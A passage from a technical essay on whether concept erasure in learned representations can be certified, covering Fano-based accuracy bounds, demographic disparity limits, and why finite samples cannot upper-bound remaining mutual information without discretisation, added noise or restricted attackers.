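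Accuracy discards some of the evidence, however. In the running example, the best classifier's cross-entropy loss gives the full 0.76 bits. Accuracy also ignores which types of error a classifier makes. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" for 20% of inputs and is always right on those, but is right on only 62.5% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 70%, from which Fano's inequality gives 0.12 bits. The mutual information between its guesses and the label is 0.24 bits, which is also a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the label, by the data processing inequality. Hledík and colleagues note that neuroscientists use this method, which requires only a table of guesses against true labels.

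Hellman and Raviv's upper bound on the information, H(Z) − 2e, requires e to be the error rate of the best possible predictor. An observed error rate may be higher, so it cannot be used in the same way here. A 6.7% error rate would give a limit of 0.87 bits, which the true information could exceed. For the label that is the product of two signs, every linear classifier is wrong at least a quarter of the time, and one that always guesses the same value is wrong half the time. An error rate of one half would give an upper limit of zero bits, although the representation contains the whole bit.

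Observed accuracy alone, however low, doesn't give an upper bound on the information, because a better predictor might exist. No finite sample can rule that out without further assumptions.

### Rare concepts

Accuracy is even less informative when one class is rare. If 5% of patients have a chest tube, the label's entropy is only 0.286 bits, and always guessing "no" is right 95% of the time. Fano's inequality gives 0.286 − h(0.05) = 0 bits for this accuracy, as it should for a guess that ignores the representation.

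Information can remain even if no predictor is more accurate than always guessing the more common label. Suppose the probability of a chest tube is 9% for half of the representations and 1% for the other half. The best guess is "no" for both halves, so the best accuracy is 95%, but the mutual information is 0.028 bits, about a tenth of the label's entropy.

The remaining information can be much larger. Suppose 90% of the representations rule out a chest tube and the other 10% leave a probability of one half. "No" is still an optimal guess for every representation, yet the representation contains 0.186 bits of information about the label, or 65% of its entropy. A recipient could use it to identify a small group whose probability of having a chest tube is ten times the average. This is the most information that can remain without improving on the majority guess, because a Bayes error of 5%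 requires H(Z|X) to be at least 0.1 bits.

A better measure for rare concepts is how much more often a classifier flags cases with the concept than cases without it. A rule that flags the half of patients with the 9% risk will flag 90% of those who had a chest tube and 48% of those who did not. The 42-point difference makes the leak obvious, even though the rule's accuracy is only 54%.

### Demographic disparity

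The same difference is a common measure of fairness. Let D be a yes-or-no decision based on the representation, such as whether to invite a candidate to an interview, and let Z be membership of one of two groups. The demographic disparity of the decision rule is

Δ = |P(D = yes | Z = 1) − P(D = yes | Z = 0)|.

A rule that invites 30% of men and 20% of women has a disparity of 0.1. With more than two groups, Δ is the largest difference between any pair.

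Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that mutual information limits the disparity of every decision rule that uses only the representation. They point out that the data processing inequality alone does not imply this, because it limits the information in a decision but not the difference in selection rates. If one group has share p, their bound in nats is

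I(X;Z) ≥ p f((1−p)Δ) + (1−p) f(pΔ),

where f(V) is the larger of ln((2+V)/(2−V)) − 2V/(2+V) and V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288.

The proof starts from the distance V between the two groups' distributions, defined as the integral of the absolute difference between their densities. A rule's disparity cannot exceed V. The two groups' distributions lie at distances (1−p)V and pV from their mixture, and by a known inequality, the KL divergence between two distributions is at least f of the distance between them. The mutual information is the weighted sum of the two groups' KL divergences from the mixture, so the result follows.

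This proof is looser than necessary. V can be as large as 2, but a disparity can't exceed 1. The rule with the largest disparity says yes exactly where one group's density is higher, and those regions account for only half of V. One can therefore replace Δ with 2Δ in the bound. Keeping only the term V²/2 then gives a simple formula:

Δ ≤ √( I / (2p(1−p)) ), with I in nats.

For two groups of equal size and 0.1 bits of mutual information, this bound limits the disparity to 0.37, while the original bound allows 0.74. In the chest tube example, with risks of 9% and 1%, the formula gives 0.45, close to the actual 0.42.

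*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the original bound on a census dataset in which about 67% of people belong to one group. To guarantee a disparity of at most 0.2, the information had to stay below 0.0044 nats. The resulting representations had disparities near zero but were less useful for prediction, so Luo and colleagues judged the constraint too strict. The tighter formula would have allowed 0.018 nats, four times as much. The quantity their method limited was also larger than the mutual information, because it included what the representation retained about the person's other features.

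Luo and colleagues give another example from Gupta and colleagues' results, in which a representation with about 0.035 nats of mutual information had a disparity of about 0.15. To guarantee a disparity that low, the original bound would require at most 0.0025 nats, and the tighter one at most about 0.01. Luo and colleagues conclude that 0.035 nats is low enough in practice. But 0.15 is the disparity of one classifier, and another classifier using the same representation might have a larger one.

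Luo and colleagues' preferred method instead trains an adversary to predict group membership and calculates a confidence limit on its disparity. This avoids estimating mutual information, but the guarantee relies on the adversary being the best possible one, so the method has the same weakness as inferring an upper bound from an observed accuracy.

### How much remaining information is tolerable?

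A tolerable amount follows from the highest accuracy one is willing to allow. For a balanced binary label, Fano's inequality guarantees that no predictor exceeds accuracy a if the information is at most 1 − h(a) bits:

| Accuracy limit | Tolerable information (bits) | Largest possible disparity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 0.10 |
| 52% | 0.0012 | 0.04 |
| 51% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

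Above 0.1 bits, some predictor certainly exceeds 55%. Between 0.0072 and 0.1 bits, it depends on how the information is distributed across inputs.

For a rare concept, it makes more sense to limit the disparity. Keeping it below 0.1 requires mutual information of at most 2p(1−p) · 0.01 nats, which is 0.0072 bits for a balanced label and 0.0014 bits for one with 5% prevalence.

These limits apply to one representation per person. If a recipient has representations of ten radiographs of the same patient, and they are independent given the label, their total information about the label can be up to ten times that in one. Each representation could then contain only 0.0007 bits about the label if accuracy is to stay below 55%.

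Mutual information is also an average, so a small value does not guarantee protection for each patient. With 0.0072 bits remaining, a representation could reveal the labels of 72 in 10,000 patients with certainty and nothing about the others. The best accuracy across all patients would be 50.4%, well within the limit. To rule this out, a hospital would need to limit how certain a recipient can be about any one patient, which mutual information cannot do unless it is exactly zero.

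Even the 55% limit corresponds to 0.005 nats, which is smaller than most of the errors in Foresti and colleagues' benchmark when the variables were dependent.

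## Can a finite sample certify that little information remains?

A hospital that wants to ensure every recipient's accuracy stays below 55% could show that at most 0.0072 bits remain. To do this, it needs an upper bound on the mutual information, meaning a number computed from samples that is at least as large as the true value with, say, 95% confidence. When the label is binary, sample size is hardly an obstacle to lower bounds, but upper bounds are much harder to get. If the representation is continuous and we assume nothing else about it, a valid upper bound is almost always the label's whole entropy, which we knew before collecting any data.

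### Why no sample can rule out a leak

Suppose an erasure has worked perfectly, so the representation X is independent of a balanced binary label Z. An auditor has n = 10,000 labelled samples. Now construct a second distribution:

1. Cut the representation space into M = 10¹⁰ cells, each equally likely to contain a new input. Slicing along one continuous coordinate is enough.
2. Flip a fair coin once for each cell and record the result.
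3. Give every input the result recorded for its cell as its label.

Under the second distribution X determines Z, so the mutual information is one bit (up to a negligible imbalance between the classes). But the probability that any two of the 10,000 samples share a cell is at most n(n−1)/(2M), or about 0.5%. If no two do, every label comes from its own coin flip, as it would if X and Z were independent, so the auditor can't tell the two distributions apart.

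Any rule that gives a valid upper bound with 95% confidence for every distribution must give a bound of at least one bit at least 95% of the time on samples from the second distribution. It must therefore give such a bound at least 94.5% of the time on samples from the first, where the true value is zero. Collecting more data doesn't help, because for any n we can choose M far above n².

The argument also covers imperfect erasures, where the label's probability varies with the representation. We then use a biased coin in each cell, with its bias set to the label's average probability over the inputs in that cell.

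McAllester and Stratos limited the lower bounds a sample can certify by constructing a distribution that has little information but could have produced the same sample. Their limit is far above one bit. Here the constructed distribution has as much information as the label allows, so the sample cannot certify an upper bound below that maximum.

### The same obstacle for error rates and label probabilities

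The Bayes error is also 50% for the first distribution and zero for the second, which is the largest possible difference. Because samples from the two distributions are practically the same, any estimate of the Bayes error is wrong by about 25 percentage points or more on average for at least one of them.

Even with a good estimator, the trouble such distributions cause at one sample size need not soon disappear as the sample grows. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) proved in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* that for any sequence of estimators, and any sequence of error levels that falls to zero, however slowly, some distribution makes the expected error exceed those levels at infinitely many sample sizes. This is true even if X takes only whole-number values.

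Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied the more detailed question of how probable each label is given a particular x. Barber proved that if X has no repeated values, any interval for this probability with 90% coverage for all distributions must also contain the label itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. After a perfect erasure of a balanced label, the probability is ½ everywhere, and the interval's average length is at least 0.9 out of a possible 1, whatever the sample size.

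Barber's proof is similar to the one with cells. Barber draws a long list of M points from the true distribution, fixes a label for each, and treats the list as the whole population. A sample of n points from the list contains a repeat with probability at most n²/M, and without repeats it looks like a sample from the original distribution. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, add that knowing the distribution of X exactly would not help, since the uncertainty is about the labels given X. So even unlimited unlabelled data would not solve the auditor's problem.

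Labels assigned by coin flips in ten billion cells are admittedly contrived, and an attacker with only 10,000 labelled examples could not exploit them either. But an attacker may know more than the auditor, for instance from other records of the same patients. A hospital might reasonably accept that risk, but it would then be claiming only that attackers with limited knowledge will fail, which is weaker than claiming that little mutual information remains.

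### Upper bounds that need the answer

Several formulas are called upper bounds on mutual information, but they are valid only if we know a distribution that we would normally have to estimate.

For the variational upper bound, choose any density r(x) to stand in for the density of the representations. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ E[ln p(X|Z) − ln r(X)].

The right-hand side exceeds the mutual information by the KL divergence of p(x) from r(x), which is never negative. The bound J for Gaussian classes is the special case in which r is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as X. The formula requires the true density of each class, p(x|z), in all d dimensions. If we use a fitted density instead, the value falls by the KL divergence of the true class density from the fitted one, and may drop below the mutual information.

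Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed a contrastive bound that avoids modelling the density of X. Write P for the distribution of true pairs and Q for that of shuffled ones, as before. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ E_P[ln p(Z|X)] − E_Q[ln p(Z|X)].

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, and the bound equals the mutual information only if X and Z are independent. Otherwise the bound can be very loose. In the running example it is 2.25 nats, while the true value is 0.53 and the label's entropy is 0.69. If some representations rule out one of the classes, the bound is infinite.

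The larger problem is that we don't know p(z|x). Cheng and colleagues replace it with a trained network q(z|x), and acknowledge that the result may no longer be an upper bound. They prove that it still is one if the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the true joint distribution as to the product of the marginals.

A classifier that has learned nothing does not meet this condition. If it always gives both classes a probability of ½, both averages are ln ½ and the estimate is zero, whatever the mutual information is. On the distribution with ten billion cells, a classifier trained on 10,000 samples can do no better than this on new inputs, so the supposed upper bound would be about zero when the true value is one bit.

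Cheng and colleagues also show that when their condition fails, the error is smaller than the KL divergence of the true label probabilities from q. But held-out data can't measure this divergence, which is the amount by which an ordinary classifier bound falls short of the mutual information. CLUB may still be a useful penalty for training an eraser, the purpose Cheng and colleagues designed it for.

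### Representations with finitely many values

The impossibility proof relies on the sample containing no repeats. If an eraser maps every input to one of k fixed vectors, repeats are common, and an auditor can count the labels at each vector.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, used this to certify fairness. Their encoder is a decision tree that sends all inputs in the same leaf to the same vector. They bound Δ*, the largest demographic disparity that any decision rule using the representation can have:

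1. Fit the tree on training data.
2. Use Clopper-Pearson intervals to bound each group's share of the population. The training data will do here, because these shares do not depend on the tree.
3. On separate validation data, calculate an upper confidence limit for each group's share within each leaf. Divide the permitted error probability among the k leaves so that all the limits hold together. They determine how well anyone could guess the group from that leaf.
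4. Average these limits over a test set and add a Hoeffding term, because the frequencies of the leaves are also uncertain. This gives an upper bound S on the best adversary's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies in the two groups.
5. Report 2S − 1 as the upper bound on Δ*.

The result holds with 95% confidence for any data distribution and any later classifier.

A bound on Δ* is also a bound on mutual information. Two class distributions with largest disparity Δ* have a common part with weight 1 − Δ*. An input from the common part gives no evidence about its class, and an input from the rest can at most determine it. Therefore

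I(X;Z) ≤ Δ* · H(Z).

Jovanović and colleagues evaluated representations of a health dataset with age as the sensitive attribute. One had a measured disparity of 26.2% and a certified maximum of 39.1%, so at most 39.1% of the label's entropy remained. They trained 24 more classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all had disparities below the certified maximum.

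The gap between measured disparity and its certified maximum is wider for some representations that look nearly fair. When Jovanović and colleagues reused their representations for five new prediction tasks and required a measured disparity of at most 5%, the certified maximum ranged from 12% to 57%.

Part of this gap arises because step 3 allows for an unlucky sample in every leaf at once. One can instead compare the two classes' samples as a whole. Let Δ̂ be half the sum, over all k values, of the absolute difference between the two classes' observed frequencies. Chance differences can only raise Δ̂ on average, so its expected value is at least Δ*. Replacing one of the n₀ or n₁ samples in a class changes Δ̂ by at most 1/n₀ or 1/n₁. McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, then gives with confidence 1 − δ

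Δ* ≤ Δ̂ + √(½ ln(1/δ) · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)).

With 5,000 samples per class and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.024. The table compares the two methods when a balanced label has been perfectly erased and all k values are equally likely. For simplicity, the leaf-by-leaf results assume 10,000 validation samples and known class shares.

| Number of values k | Typical bound on Δ*, leaf by leaf | Typical bound on Δ*, whole sample |
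|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | about 1 | 0.70 |

When the representation takes ten values, the bound of 0.05 means no predictor can be right more than 52.5% of the time. For a continuous representation, no two samples coincide, so Δ̂ is always 1 and the bound is useless, as the impossibility proof implies.

### How many values are too many?

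Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) proved in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* that once the number of representation values approaches the number of samples, no auditor can be sure of training a classifier nearly as good as the best one. Most values that occur in new data are then missing from the training data, and their labels could be anything.

A finite sample can still bound how good the best classifier could be. Lee and Barber showed that distribution-free intervals for label probabilities can be narrow as long as the number of values is well below n², even if most of them never occur in the sample. With M equally likely values, the shortest possible interval has length of order M^(1/4)/n^(1/2). More generally, M is the number of values needed to cover most of the probability. Their method starts from a guess for the label probabilities and tests it on the values that occur at least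 twice.

The same idea works for mutual information when the label is balanced and all M values are equally likely. Let a be the probability that two inputs with the same representation also have the same label. If the label's probability at a value is π, the two labels agree with probability π² + (1−π)², and the entropy of the label there is at least 4π(1−π) bits. Averaging over the values gives

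I(X;Z) ≤ 2a − 1 bits.

With 50,000 samples and a million possible values, about 1,200 values occur more than once. Suppose we take one pair of inputs for each of these values, and exactly half of the pairs have matching labels. By Hoeffding's inequality, a is at most 0.535 with 95% confidence, so at most 0.07 bits remain. With ten billion values and 10,000 samples, we would expect only 0.005 pairs of inputs to share a value, so the method would almost certainly have no pairs to compare.

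These certificates require a representation that retains limited information about its input. With 100 possible values, it retains at most 6.6 bits. That was often enough for the tabular data in *FARE*, where the best accuracy was at most 1.5 percentage points below that of the unedited data. In an interpretability experiment, however, replacing a language model's activations with one of 100 fixed vectors would destroy far more information than just the concept under study.

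### Adding known noise

The variational upper bound works if we add the noise ourselves, because we then know the conditional distribution it requires. We first scale any representation longer than R down to length R. We then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate and call the result X′.

Given the original X, the new representation X′ is Gaussian with mean X. Let r be a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean zero. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ², so X′ contains at most R²/(2σ²) nats of information about X. By the data processing inequality,

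I(X′;Z) ≤ R²/(2σ²).

This bound needs no samples and no assumption about the data. To guarantee at most 0.01 nats, we need σ ≈ 7.1R.

This guarantee requires a lot of noise. In the running example, a typical representation has length 28, so σ would have to be about 198, while the class means are only 3 apart. The true mutual information would fall to about 0.00003 nats, far below the guaranteed bound of 0.01. Noise with a standard deviation of 10.6 would have been enough, but we would need to know the distribution to know that.

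The noise also obscures every other property of the input, so the representation is safe but nearly useless. Since X′ contains at most 0.01 nats of information about X, Fano's inequality implies that nobody could use X′ to answer any balanced yes-or-no question about the input with more than 57% accuracy.

One can also use less noise and rely partly on data. Gitiaux and Rangwala analyse this approach with chi-squared information, which resembles mutual information but averages squared relative differences between distributions instead of logarithms of their ratios. They prove that if the chi-squared information between the input and its representation is finite, an auditor with n samples can train a classifier whose disparity falls short of the maximum by an amount that shrinks like n^(−1/2) on average. Chi-squared information is at most k − 1 for an encoder with k possible values, but it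 has no finite limit for injective encoders. For these, Gitiaux and Rangwala conclude that no auditor can give a guarantee that holds for all distributions. If a language model's representations identify their inputs, as Nikolaou and colleagues found, the model is an injective encoder and this conclusion applies to it.

Gaussian noise makes the chi-squared information finite for any encoder with bounded output. Gitiaux and Rangwala's bound on the auditor's expected shortfall is then

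2 exp(R²/(2σ²)) · (n₀^(−1/2) + n₁^(−1/2)).

The formula does not include the number of dimensions. Their proof gives a larger constant in the exponent than their theorem states, so the formula is a better guide to the rate than to the exact sample size. In one experiment on census data, they used σ = 0.015 with 34,000 training records. Even with the theorem's smaller constant and groups of equal size, the formula then gives a value below 1 only if no representation is longer than about 0.04.

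Jovanović and colleagues object that guarantees on the average over samples give no assurance about the particular sample an organisation has. The whole-sample bound for finitely many values also works with noise, so it avoids this objection. We place a Gaussian cloud of width σ around each sample, average the clouds within each class, and let Δ̂ be half the integral of the absolute difference between the two averages. Random sampling can approximate the integral. Δ̂ is again too high on average, and adding the same 0.024 gives a 95% upper bound with 5,000 fresh samples per class.

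With too little noise, the clouds do not overlap, so Δ̂ is close to 1 even after a perfect erasure. The table lists sample sizes large enough to keep this upward bias below 0.1 in the worst case. These sizes are calculated from the chi-squared divergence between two Gaussians at most 2R apart.

| Noise σ | Information about the input, at most (nats) | Samples per class that are enough |
|---|---|---|
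| 7.1R | 0.01 | 9 |
| 2R | 0.125 | 172 |
| R | 0.5 | 5,400 |
| R/2 | 2 | 890 million |

In many dimensions, representations of length R may be nearly perpendicular, and so closer together than in the worst case. About 300,000 samples per class would then be enough for σ = R/2. But the required number still grows exponentially with (R/σ)², so a feasible audit can only certify representations so noisy that they contain little information about anything.

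### Assuming smoothness

The distribution with ten billion cells requires the label to change abruptly between neighbouring points. If we assume the label's probability changes by at most L per unit of distance, nearby points can substitute for repeats.

Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, study how to estimate the lowest mean squared error that any function of X can achieve in predicting a variable. They note that no estimate converges quickly for all distributions, and examine two estimators that rely on smoothness. This error gives an upper bound on mutual information. If the lowest error for a balanced binary label is e, the mutual information between X and the label is at most 1 − 4e bits.

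In hundreds of dimensions, however, even the nearest points are far apart. If the points in each pair are a distance r apart, the bound from matching labels becomes 2a − 1 + 2Lr bits. In the running example r is about 36, so L must be at most 0.00014 to keep the extra term below 0.01 bits. With L that small, the label's probability could differ by only about 0.005 between two typical points. The assumption alone would then limit the mutual information to less than 0.0001 bits, without any labelled data. An assumption strong enough to make the bound useful would therefore already imply that the erasure worked.

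The same difficulty arises under more general smoothness assumptions. Lee and Barber show that if the label probability has known smoothness β, we can build confidence intervals whose length shrinks at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)). For β = 1 and d = 768, halving the length takes about 10²³² times as many samples. They also note that this rate can't be achieved if β is unknown, so we can't learn the right β from the data.

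Some earlier fairness guarantees depend on other assumptions about the distribution. Jovanović and colleagues mention one that holds only if the data follow a mixture of Gaussians. It would be hard to defend any of these assumptions for a language model's activations with the confidence that a certificate requires.

### Restricting the attacker

Another option is to limit the attackers instead of the distribution. Suppose an attacker must choose from a list of N classifiers that we fixed before collecting the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, with confidence 1 − δ, no classifier on the list has a true accuracy more than

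√(ln(N/δ)/(2n))

above its accuracy on the sample. If all of them do badly on the sample, they will all do badly on new data.

The list can be very long because the margin depends on N only through its logarithm. A linear classifier for 768 dimensions has 769 parameters. If each is stored in 16 bits, there are 2^12,304 possible classifiers. With 50,000 samples the margin is 29 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 1.7 million samples. An MLP with 128 hidden units has 98,561 parameters, so a 5-point margin takes about 220 million samples.

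VC dimension measures a family's flexibility better than a count of its classifiers does. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family's classifiers can label in every possible way. A more flexible family still needs more data, and if the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough for all distributions. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) derive lower bounds of this kind for learning from examples.

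The auditor must also find the classifier on the list that does best on the sample. This is easy for a linear classifier with a cross-entropy loss, because the loss is convex. Training an MLP is not guaranteed to find the best one, as shown by the MLP that failed to detect gender in Gemma 3 12B after LEACE.

Even a successful audit of this kind limits only V-information, so Jovanović and colleagues reject such certificates for data that others will use.

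### What erasers that aim for independence can claim

Several recent erasers, including those in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, *MUtE* and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, are designed for full independence instead of linear guardedness. Independence is a property of the true distribution, so a proof that an ideal eraser achieves it gives little assurance about an eraser fitted to a sample, unless the fitted eraser's error on new inputs is also bounded.

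Suppose we have 5,000 continuous representations from each of two classes. We pair each one from the first class with a different one from the second, and build an eraser that maps both to their midpoint. The erasure is perfect on these 10,000 inputs, because every output occurs exactly once in each class. But the pairing doesn't determine how the eraser maps any other input, so the eraser could leave the classes completely separate on new data.

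Testing on new data is therefore essential, but for continuous outputs the impossibility proof applies to every test. Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator uses kernels, which can detect nonlinear dependence that linear methods miss. But on samples from the distribution with ten billion cells, any kernel statistic would almost always look the same as under independence. Low probe accuracy or a low mutual information estimate has the same limitation. A sample can certify erasure when representations have finitely many values, which is also the case in which *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves its bound on how much information an eraser can retain.

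The gap between measured and actual erasure also appears in experiments. Gitiaux and Rangwala trained encoders against an auditor, an adversarial network with seven hidden layers that tried to predict the sensitive attribute. They then trained a new classifier on the finished representations, built from the layers of the decoder (the network that reconstructs the input from its representation) plus four more. One dataset consisted of two spiral sheets in three dimensions, and the other of images of simple shapes. The table gives the median disparity that each auditor and each new classifier found over 100 runs.

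| Data | Training method | Auditor | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | Adversary, cross-entropy loss | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Spirals | Adversary, absolute loss | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Spirals | Added noise, no adversary | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Shapes | Adversary, cross-entropy loss | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Shapes | Adversary, absolute loss | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Shapes | Added noise, no adversary | 0.14 | 0.20 |

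For the spirals, the adversaries detected almost no dependence between the representations and the attribute, but another network could predict the attribute well from the same representations. This happened because the encoders had learned to defeat those particular adversaries.

Adding noise brought the two measurements much closer together, although the new classifier's was still higher than the auditor's. The noise method's auditor measures the disparity of one particular classifier, so its result can be below the maximum disparity but not above it. The noise also raised the error in reconstructing the original data from at most 0.09 to 1.19 for the spirals, but the error stayed at 0.01 for the shapes.

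An organisation that needs a certificate can combine these methods. The hospital could apply any nonlinear eraser to its radiograph representations, divide the output space into 100 cells using separate data, and release only the cell numbers. If the eraser had worked, data from 5,000 new patients with a chest tube and 5,000 without would typically be enough to certify a disparity of at most about 0.10. No recipient could then guess a balanced label with more than about 55% accuracy by any method. But the cell number would also give them at most 6.6 bits of information about each radiograph.
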